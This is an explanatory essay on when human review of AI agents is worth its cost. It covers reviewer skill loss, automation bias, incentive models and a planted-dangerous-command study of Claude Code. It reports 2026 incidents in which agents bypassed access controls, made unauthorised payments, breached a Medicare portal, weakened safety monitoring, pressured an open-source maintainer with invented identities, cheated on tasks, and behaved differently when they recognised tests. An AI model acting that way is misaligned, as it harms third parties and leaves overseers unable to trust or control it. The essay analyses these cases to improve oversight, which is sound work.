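Several features of the trial made it reasonable to reduce review. The software did one narrow job, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The researchers compared reduced review directly with the old amount. Cancers eventually came to light even if no radiologist had noticed them, so the researchers could count failures in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which had already found no decline in detection.

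MASAI therefore supports going from two readers to one, but provides little evidence about removing the remaining reader. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, offers some evidence on that step. AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, but radiologists also read the same mammograms.

General-purpose agents rarely meet these conditions. The same agent may answer customers and edit databases, and some of its errors may never be discovered. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and completed its follow-up in December 2025, and a company might replace its model several times in such a period. A trial like this also has to be large. With over 50,000 women in each group, MASAI could only just rule out a 20% rise in a failure that affects fewer than two women in 1,000.

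Some narrow uses of agents could meet the conditions. An airline could randomly assign refund requests to full or reduced review and compare later complaints and payment disputes. It would have results in months and could keep full review for large or unusual refunds. But good results would justify reducing review only for refunds, even if the same agent also changed bookings.

### Reasons that don't depend on the error rate

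Some reasons for human oversight, such as accountability, would remain even if an agent never made a mistake. When an agent causes harm, the business may blame the developer, and the developer may say that the business set the agent up badly. The injured person needs to know who is responsible.

People also want to contest decisions about their own lives. Someone refused a loan gains little from hearing that the system is right 99.9% of the time. They may have facts the system lacked, or think the lending rule itself is unfair. Gaube and colleagues count judgments about justice and fairness as part of oversight, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists human authority and judgment in context among the reasons to involve a person.

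Legitimacy matters most when a public body uses the agent. Citizens may accept an unwelcome decision from officials they can question and vote out, but reject the same decision from a system that nobody can hold accountable.

Critics of routine review reasonably reply that a nominal reviewer serves none of these purposes. A clerk who approves hundreds of decisions a day can't explain any one of them or give an appeal a fair hearing. The arrangement can even weaken accountability if the clerk takes the blame for errors caused by a workload that managers set.

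This reply refutes the case for a token approval step, but the reasons for oversight still hold, and they require different arrangements. In the Air Canada case, a tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger without needing to find an employee who had approved the message. The right to contest a decision requires someone with the time and authority to reverse it, but only in disputed cases. If people appealed 1% of 100,000 decisions and each appeal cost $100, the total would be $100,000, a fifth of the cost of reviewing every decision at $5. But appeals don't help people who don't know that an agent decided their case or who can't afford to complain.

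The legitimacy of an agent's decisions depends even less on checking each one. If a city council lets an agent allocate public housing, elected councillors should still set the priorities in public and be able to change them, even if the agent applies those priorities perfectly.

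## Can greater capability raise the need for oversight even as errors fall?

Better agents make harmful errors less often, which weakens the case for reviewing their work. But people also give them longer tasks, harder problems and access to more systems, so each remaining failure can do more damage and is harder for a reviewer to spot.

### More damage, and less chance of catching it

Suppose the company from the earlier example replaces its agent, which did small jobs, with one that rebuilds whole systems. The figures are invented:

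| | Old agent, small jobs | New agent, large jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error | 1% | 0.1% |
| Damage if nobody stops it | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Share of errors a reviewer catches | 50% | 10% |
| Cost of one review | $5 | $200 |
| Expected saving from a review | $50 | $100 |
| Expected harm remaining after review | $50 | $900 |

The new agent makes a tenth as many harmful errors, yet each job leaves 18 times as much expected harm after review. The company needs more protection than before, but its current review no longer pays for itself, since it costs $200 and saves $100. The company could look for reviewers who catch enough more than 20% of errors to make review worth its cost again. It could also restrict what the agent can reach. If no error could do more than $10,000 of damage, the expected harm would fall to $10 per job without any review.

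With these catch rates, the remaining harm per job rises only if the damage per error grows more than about 5.6 times. If each large job replaced more than 18 small ones, the company's total expected harm would fall. The danger comes mainly from using better agents for new and riskier work.

More capable agents can also do more damage with the same access. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let agents use the open internet during a cyber test so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Some of the agents used the connection to target real people. A weaker model with the same connection would probably have failed the test without targeting anyone.

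The work also becomes harder to check because there is more of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, much of it written by Claude. If engineers spend the same number of hours on review, they have about an eighth as much time for each line. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

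### Mistakes and unwanted actions

A falling error rate shows only that an agent fails less often when it tries to do what its user wants. The agent can also succeed at something its user would never have allowed, and the error rate doesn't include those actions.

Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 research tasks and gives up on the other ten because the data it needs is behind an access control. Its successor gets round the control in eight of those ten cases and completes 98 tasks. The error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but unauthorised actions rise from none to eight.

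*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar case. An internal OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked its request. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in the model's written reasoning, so ignorance is a poor explanation. The separate AI model that graded the task did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that when a grader misses cheating, it rewards the model for cheating and makes it more likely to cheat again.

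METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had cheated. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

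The evidence so far suggests that agents pursue their assigned tasks too hard, which is less alarming than if they were pursuing plans of their own. It also suggests that the problem won't disappear as agents improve, because misbehaviour is linked to task difficulty and people tend to give their hardest tasks to their most capable agents.

### The incidents of 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June. On 26 June, for example, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September. It published four cases that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September.

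Also in June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal without authorisation while researching public spending on medicines. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the agent reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that OpenAI saw no sign it had reached personal details. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach's direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

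In October, ABC News reported two cases in which agents had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring. Even a few such cases matter, because a company with weaker monitoring may never find out what else its agents did.

The AISI incident is the best documented. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

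#### Counts without a number of uses

AISI recorded how many runs it made, so we can calculate how often agents overstepped. They did so in 8% of runs overall. Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models did not overstep in any of their combined 44 runs.

These rates come from one test under unusually permissive conditions. They are also hard to generalise because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so its behaviour may have raised the count for several runs.

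OpenAI's 19 cases come without a total number of runs, so we can't calculate how often its agents misbehaved. The rate would be about one in 5,000 if there were 100,000 runs, but about one in five million if there were 100 million. A company might tolerate the lower rate and stop all its agents at the higher one.

The dates don't show a trend either. The fall in cases after June may mean OpenAI's countermeasures worked, since the company has now blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. But if OpenAI often takes two or three months to discover a case, it would not yet have known about many of the August and September cases in mid-October.

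Companies also decide what to publish. In September, OpenAI released its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Earlier, it had kept quiet about agents that hijacked a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the event was similar to ones it had already shared. The agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits, which a researcher could count as one incident or as thousands.

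Independent counts have the same weakness. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a Centre for Long-Term Resilience study that found 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold in six months, but people may also have used agents much more or become keener to post their strangest conversations. Without figures for both, nobody can say whether a typical agent became more likely to scheme.

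One well-documented case is still enough to prove that a model can do something. That is useful to know when a single success could cause serious harm, even if one case is little evidence of how often the model would succeed.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

Controlled tests have a known number of runs, but leading models can often recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves in use.

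Let q be the chance that a model misbehaves when it believes a situation is real, and r the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

measured rate = (1 − r) × q

Suppose q is 1% for two successive models, but the first recognises half of its tests and the second recognises 95%. The measured rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, so the second model looks ten times better behaved, although both would behave the same in use.

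A record without failures is also less informative when the model recognises that it is being tested. By the 3/n rule, 300 trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%. If the model recognised 90% of the trials as tests, only the other 30 tested its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit rises to about 10%.

The bias can also run the other way, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things it would not do if it believed real people were involved. AISI does not yet know when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed.

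In March, METR (2026) conducted an outside review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken assessments of whether it behaves as intended. In its later study of four companies, METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, and drew instead on incidents that companies had reported and on cheating in METR's own tasks.

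Investigators can look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this may be getting harder. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model showed a substantial decline in how much the reasoning reveals about potential misbehaviour.

### The case for fewer human overseers

Some evidence suggests that newer models misbehave less per action. Recent leading models broke the rules much less often in the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, and the indexes that Trout and colleagues cite imply that incidents per unit of use fell by 80% over two years.

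Anthropic also reports that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is good evidence that mistakes are becoming rarer, though another Claude model judged whether the tasks succeeded. It is weaker evidence that unwanted actions are becoming rarer, because staff can't correct actions they don't notice. None of these figures measures what a model does when the easiest way to finish a task is to break a rule.

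The 2026 incidents also had ordinary causes that companies can fix. OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. AISI found a similar problem in its own test, where faulty instructions sometimes led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended limits. But in other runs agents exceeded those limits even though they had everything they needed, so better task design would probably prevent only some of these cases.

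A bolder argument is that better models will make better overseers. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, OpenAI, January 2026) showed that reasoning models can use people's reactions to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers missed and that caused past incidents on its chat service.

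However, greater capability helps the agent as well as the overseer. In experiments from early 2026, METR found that detection depends on how strong the monitoring model is relative to the model doing the work. If both improve together, detection may not improve.

An automated overseer can also misbehave. In OpenAI's case from 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* guide warns developers that its monitoring can miss problems and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

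Better AI overseers are a good reason for people to stop reading every routine action. People would still need to test the overseers, investigate what they flag and decide what agents may access. This work could take fewer hours than reviewing each action, but it takes more skill.

### AI that does AI research

Agents that help build AI systems are the hardest case for oversight. They work on difficult, open-ended problems, often with access to a company's most valuable systems. They also write code that trains and monitors later models, so an undetected fault can affect a whole generation of agents. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

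METR's October 2026 assessment at Anthropic is the most detailed outside look at how much this speeds up research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. Over eleven weeks, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

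The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

The public evidence for acceleration is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic's capability index shows a 1.9-fold acceleration, but the 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

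Unreleased models also matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Outsiders can't tell whether the pace has lastingly changed without the evidence Anthropic redacted, and even that might not be enough, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

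Even a doubling would mean a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so

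labour needed = (speed-up in algorithms)² = 4 to 9 times as much

Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by ten. Anthropic staff informally put the multiplier at about twelve. Cotra's figure depends heavily on METR's estimate. If progress has sped up by only 1.4 times, the same calculation gives a multiplier of about two to three, before allowing for improvements becoming harder to find.

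With a tenfold multiplier and the same review hours, people could give each piece of work only a tenth as much attention. Anthropic would have to review less of the work, rely more on AI reviewers, or slow down. The assessment does not show whether safety work is keeping up, because Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". But according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

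METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. It also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's study of the four companies found that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. These limits depend on people being willing and able to investigate. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so investigators would need to improve too.

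## How well do people catch rare errors, and when do automated checks do better?

People can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes only if they notice them. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about automated factories and aircraft, gives reasons to doubt that they would. Engineers automate what they know how to, which leaves operators with the rare situations that nobody planned for. Operators also get less practice, because the machine does the everyday work that taught them how the process behaves. When the machine fails, someone who has hardly touched the controls for months has to take over.

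Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge whether an agent's next step is safe, an overseer has to know the task well and keep track of what the agent has been doing. Using agents for a long time weakens both abilities.

### Losing practice

The best recent evidence on how AI help affects skill comes from a randomised trial by Anthropic, in which software developers (52 of them, according to PPC Land) learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI help. Those with AI help finished only slightly sooner and averaged 50% on a quiz about concepts they had just used, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. This is more worrying for future reviewers than for current ones, because the trial measured how well people learn something new and provides little evidence about whether experts lose skills they already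 have.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) models the loss of existing skill. Suppose a radiologist works through a share h of cases properly and leaves the rest to the AI, which fails on a share π of all cases. Each failure the radiologist works through adds φ to their skill, and each case left to the AI takes away γ. Their skill holds steady only if

φπh ≥ γ(1 − h), so h ≥ γ / (φπ + γ)

If φ and γ are equal, the radiologist must work through 91% of cases when the AI fails on 10% of them, and 99% when it fails on 1%. The radiologist therefore needs more practice when the AI is better, which is a problem for a hospital that bought the AI to save time.

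This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper also considers a version in which people learn from checking correct outputs too. The required practice still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn as much from a correct case as from a failure, but the rise can be tiny. If they learn half as much from a correct case, the required share of practice goes from about 65% to 66%. Radiologists probably do learn from ordinary scans. If so, they would need plenty of regular practice, but hardly any more as the software improves.

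### Automation bias

Even a skilled reviewer may accept a wrong suggestion because a machine made it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or overlooked problems the automated system had missed. The pilots made errors about 55% of the time in scenarios where they could have checked the information they needed.

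In a randomised study by Wang and colleagues (2023), 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament in knee scans, with and without AI help. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with that help. Nearly half of the errors were therefore ones that a human reviewer is supposed to prevent. The figure is a share of errors, not of scans, so if the clinicians had misread one scan in ten, automation bias would have caused a mistake on fewer than one in twenty. They could also have made fewer errors with the AI than without it.

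Inexperience makes the problem worse. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers of medical images gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time, but only 19.8% of the time when the AI suggested a wrong one.

People also try less hard when they expect the AI to be right. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants made less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. A reviewer can therefore accept the AI's errors and also overrule it when it is right. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites an earlier paper by the same three economists, in which leaving the fact-checking entirely to the AI worked better than combining the AI with people.

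A well-known experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that recruiters made worse decisions with a good AI adviser than with a poor one. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the headline measure was not the one Dell'Acqua had registered in advance. On the registered measure, which used the recruiters' confidence in each decision, the group with the poor AI still did better, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Collins would also be very surprised if the good AI did not beat the recruiters on this measure. The experiment is some evidence that good AI makes people lazy, but it is not a reason to choose a poor one.

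### Why vigilance gets more expensive

A reviewer who stops paying attention may be acting rationally. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. They assume that a manager usually can't see how carefully someone reviews an agent's work. The manager sees only whether the final result was right, and so pays for right results.

Take the reviewer from the earlier cost example, who needs $5 worth of effort to check an output and stops half of all errors. Let p be the agent's error rate, s the catch rate, c the cost of the effort and B a bonus for each correct result. The argument then goes like this:

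1. If the reviewer approves everything unread, the result is correct with probability 1 − p.
2. If the reviewer checks carefully, the probability is 1 − p + ps.
3. Careful checking therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus by only ps.
4. It is worth the reviewer's effort only if psB is greater than c, so B must be greater than c/(ps).

The bonus has to grow as errors become rarer, while the value of a review to the company, at $10,000 of harm per error, shrinks:

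| Agent's error rate | Bonus needed per correct result | Harm prevented per review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $500 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $5 |
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $0.50 |

The reviewer earns this bonus on nearly every output, including all those the agent got right without help. At an error rate of 1%, the company would pay almost $1,000 per output to prevent $50 of expected harm. The decision rule for review put the break-even error rate at 0.1%, but it assumed that $5 buys a careful check. If the company can pay only for results, review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 4.4%. Fines for missed errors don't solve the problem, because they would have to be as large as the bonuses and few employees could pay them.

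More elaborate pay schemes don't remove the difficulty either. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay is a linear function of correct results, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. For any other scheme based only on accuracy, such as a bonus for a month without errors, the minimum pay they derive grows much more slowly, but still without limit as errors become rarer. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, this minimum doubles for someone indifferent to risk, whereas the minimum under linear pay rises a hundredfold.

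According to Knowledge at Wharton, companies may respond by delaying adoption of better AI, dropping the human reviewer, or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The model assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, but many professionals check their work out of duty or pride, so it probably describes outsourced reviewers paid by the item better than it describes surgeons.

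To fix this, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant known errors in a small share ρ of the outputs and pay a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. Checking is then worth the effort if ρsb is greater than c, which doesn't depend on the agent's error rate. If the employer plants errors in 2% of outputs, a bonus of $500 is enough, and the average cost per review is 0.02 × 0.5 × $500, or $5. However good the agent becomes, the employer again pays only the cost of a careful check, plus the expense of making the planted errors. These errors have to look like the agent's own mistakes, or reviewers will learn to look only for the fakes. The most natural source is real mistakes that someone has already corrected, but a very reliable agent makes few of them.

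### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Planting errors is also a way to measure how much reviewers catch. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of this kind on its coding agent, Claude Code. The test compared people with the agent's "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

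A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of the automated check on the same commands:

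| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11.0%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

People stopped fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89.0%. A company that used both would stop 943 commands, raising the catch rate only to 89.6%.

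That gain would be larger if people and the check made unrelated mistakes. People stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were apparently hard for both to catch, perhaps because they looked more like ordinary work. A person who reviews everything after the check therefore prevents 6 dangerous actions, compared with 143 for a person reviewing alone for the same number of hours.

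The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Tiredness and habit are the obvious explanations, though part of the decline could be because careless testers click faster and so were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. A developer who faces hundreds of prompts a day would answer most of them after the fiftieth.

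Real users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual actions. Plans are easier to compare with what the user wanted, and they come up less often. But users may reject plans mostly over taste or design, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step. An agent may also depart from its plan, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

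### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The setting was also artificial, since testers had no code of their own to lose and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Developers working on their own systems might well stop more than 13.6%, but they would have to stop more than six times as many to match the automated check.

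A buyer also needs to know how often a check raises false alarms, since a check that blocked every action would catch 100% of errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a two-stage check, and gu-log (2026) summarises the check's early test results. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, while the full process wrongly flagged only 0.4%. However, the full process also missed more of the 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, at 17% compared with 6.6% for the first stage. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

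Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. With the March figures, the check would block about eight of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with 40 harmless ones. A person who looked only at blocked actions would see 48 items instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous. That is a much better job for a person than clicking through routine prompts. The drawback is that nobody would see the two dangerous actions the check let through, but based on the August study, a person clicking through all 10,000 prompts would probably have missed those too.

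Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another AI model graded the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is closer to real work, but users had chosen their own mode. If people keep manual approval for their most delicate systems, mistakes in those sessions will be more serious however good the review is. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often harmless sessions get flagged in each mode. The share of all sessions in each mode that were harmful would be more convincing.

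The comparison with manual approval may overstate how well people do in practice, because many users have switched much of that approval off. For them, the automated check adds review where there was none. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Tests by outsiders have had more mixed results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test in which an early version missed most of the harmful actions on deliberately ambiguous requests. Some kinds of action never reached the check, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, some still skip it. Two companies that Anthropic engaged reported better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found that after Anthropic strengthened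 the check, it missed fewer attacks, even among those Anthropic had not seen. In a test by Trajectory Labs, no attack hijacked Claude through instructions hidden in web pages or files. But almost none succeeded with the check switched off either, so this result was mostly due to the underlying models.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Such a limit works even if both the person and the automated check miss the danger.

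The August study is strong evidence against oversight in which a busy person approves a long series of mostly harmless steps. It provides much less evidence about a specialist who makes a few important decisions a week. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is defensible despite the 13.6% catch rate if reviewers know that a change is dangerous and have time to study it, but nobody in the study worked under those conditions.

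### Experienced users interrupt instead

Many users had moved away from approving each step before the automated check existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the source of the earlier figures, shows that experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupt Claude more.

The two trends are compatible because new users who approve every action can object at the next prompt and rarely need to interrupt, while users who have switched the prompts off can object only by interrupting. Anthropic therefore interprets the change as a new strategy, in which users watch the work and step in when necessary, rather than as a loss of attention. Among its own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

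But a user who interrupts an agent hasn't necessarily caught a dangerous action. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. These users are clearly paying attention to whether the work is going well, but the study can't show how often they miss something harmful.

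Interrupting also works only for mistakes that people can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly one million actions sampled from its business customers, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person has to decide on those beforehand. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether the businesses had further checks of their own.

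In the same customer data, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. Two possible reasons are that approving each step of a long job is impractical and that experienced users may bring harder jobs.

The agent can make up for some of the errors that people miss by asking for help. In Claude Code, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps only if the agent stops at the right moments. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had improved little at telling their successes from their failures on open-ended tasks, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that a silent agent is doing well.

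### What should replace the approval prompt?

Anthropic has software review routine steps, while people handle what the software blocks, along with plans and high-stakes changes. In late October it began extending auto mode from Claude Code to most of its other apps. The company wants to save human attention, and its own workforce shows why. By August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing.

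The plan assumes that people will think for themselves about the decisions that still reach them. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts who used Claude Code to analyse data and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

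Both options were reasonable, so the analysts were not wrong to agree, and the agent may have persuaded them. The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. But if an expert would have endorsed the opposite choice after a different coin flip, their approval adds little independent evidence that the choice is right. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a warning about human oversight, which is to Anthropic's credit, since the company's own approach relies on human judgment at these points.

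Mitchell and colleagues want developers to redesign agents around the person who oversees them, and several of their proposals address problems that the experiments found. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's, which would make them less likely to be swayed by it. Agents could present all the changes from a logical unit of work together, so that reviewers make fewer, more meaningful decisions. Breaks and rotation would limit the decline in reviewers' performance after many prompts, and regular work without AI would preserve the skills that Bainbridge worried people would lose. They also propose planting errors to test reviewers, and giving rest or retraining to those who miss too many.

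They add that the problem is more urgent because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later models on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of review even weaker. They present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the person tries to keep up. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but don't think these would solve the problem, because users seldom study explanations closely and a fluent one can lead them to trust the agent more than they should.

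These proposals have drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and tracking how long employees spend on each review is a form of workplace surveillance. A company that buys agents to save time may not want to spend much of that time on rotation and unaided practice. Most of the proposals come from research on older forms of automation, and there is little evidence yet on how well they work with agents.

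Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, focus more on who carries the burden of oversight. They studied a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. Like Gaube and colleagues, they conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent's limits, can see clearly what it is doing and have real control over its actions.

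Passi and Singh describe a research agent from the company Sakana AI whose experiments hit a time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A scientist who saw only the finished result could easily have missed this. Passi and Singh therefore want developers to make it easy to trace a result back to the steps that produced it, and to let users set limits before work begins. They also want organisations that use agents to give reviewers time, training and the authority to act, and to arrange for independent review after an incident.

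All three groups reject the idea that a person clicking "approve" makes an agent safe, but they differ on where to put the effort. Anthropic's approach has the best evidence for routine actions, where the same dangers recur and software doesn't tire. It is weaker where the danger depends on something only the user or the organisation knows, or where the check and the agent miss the same things. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, a maintainer of the targeted project refused the agent's malicious code. The maintainer knew the project's code and had no stake in the agent's success. Mitchell and colleagues would give oversight to experts like this, who don't benefit when the agent's work goes through.

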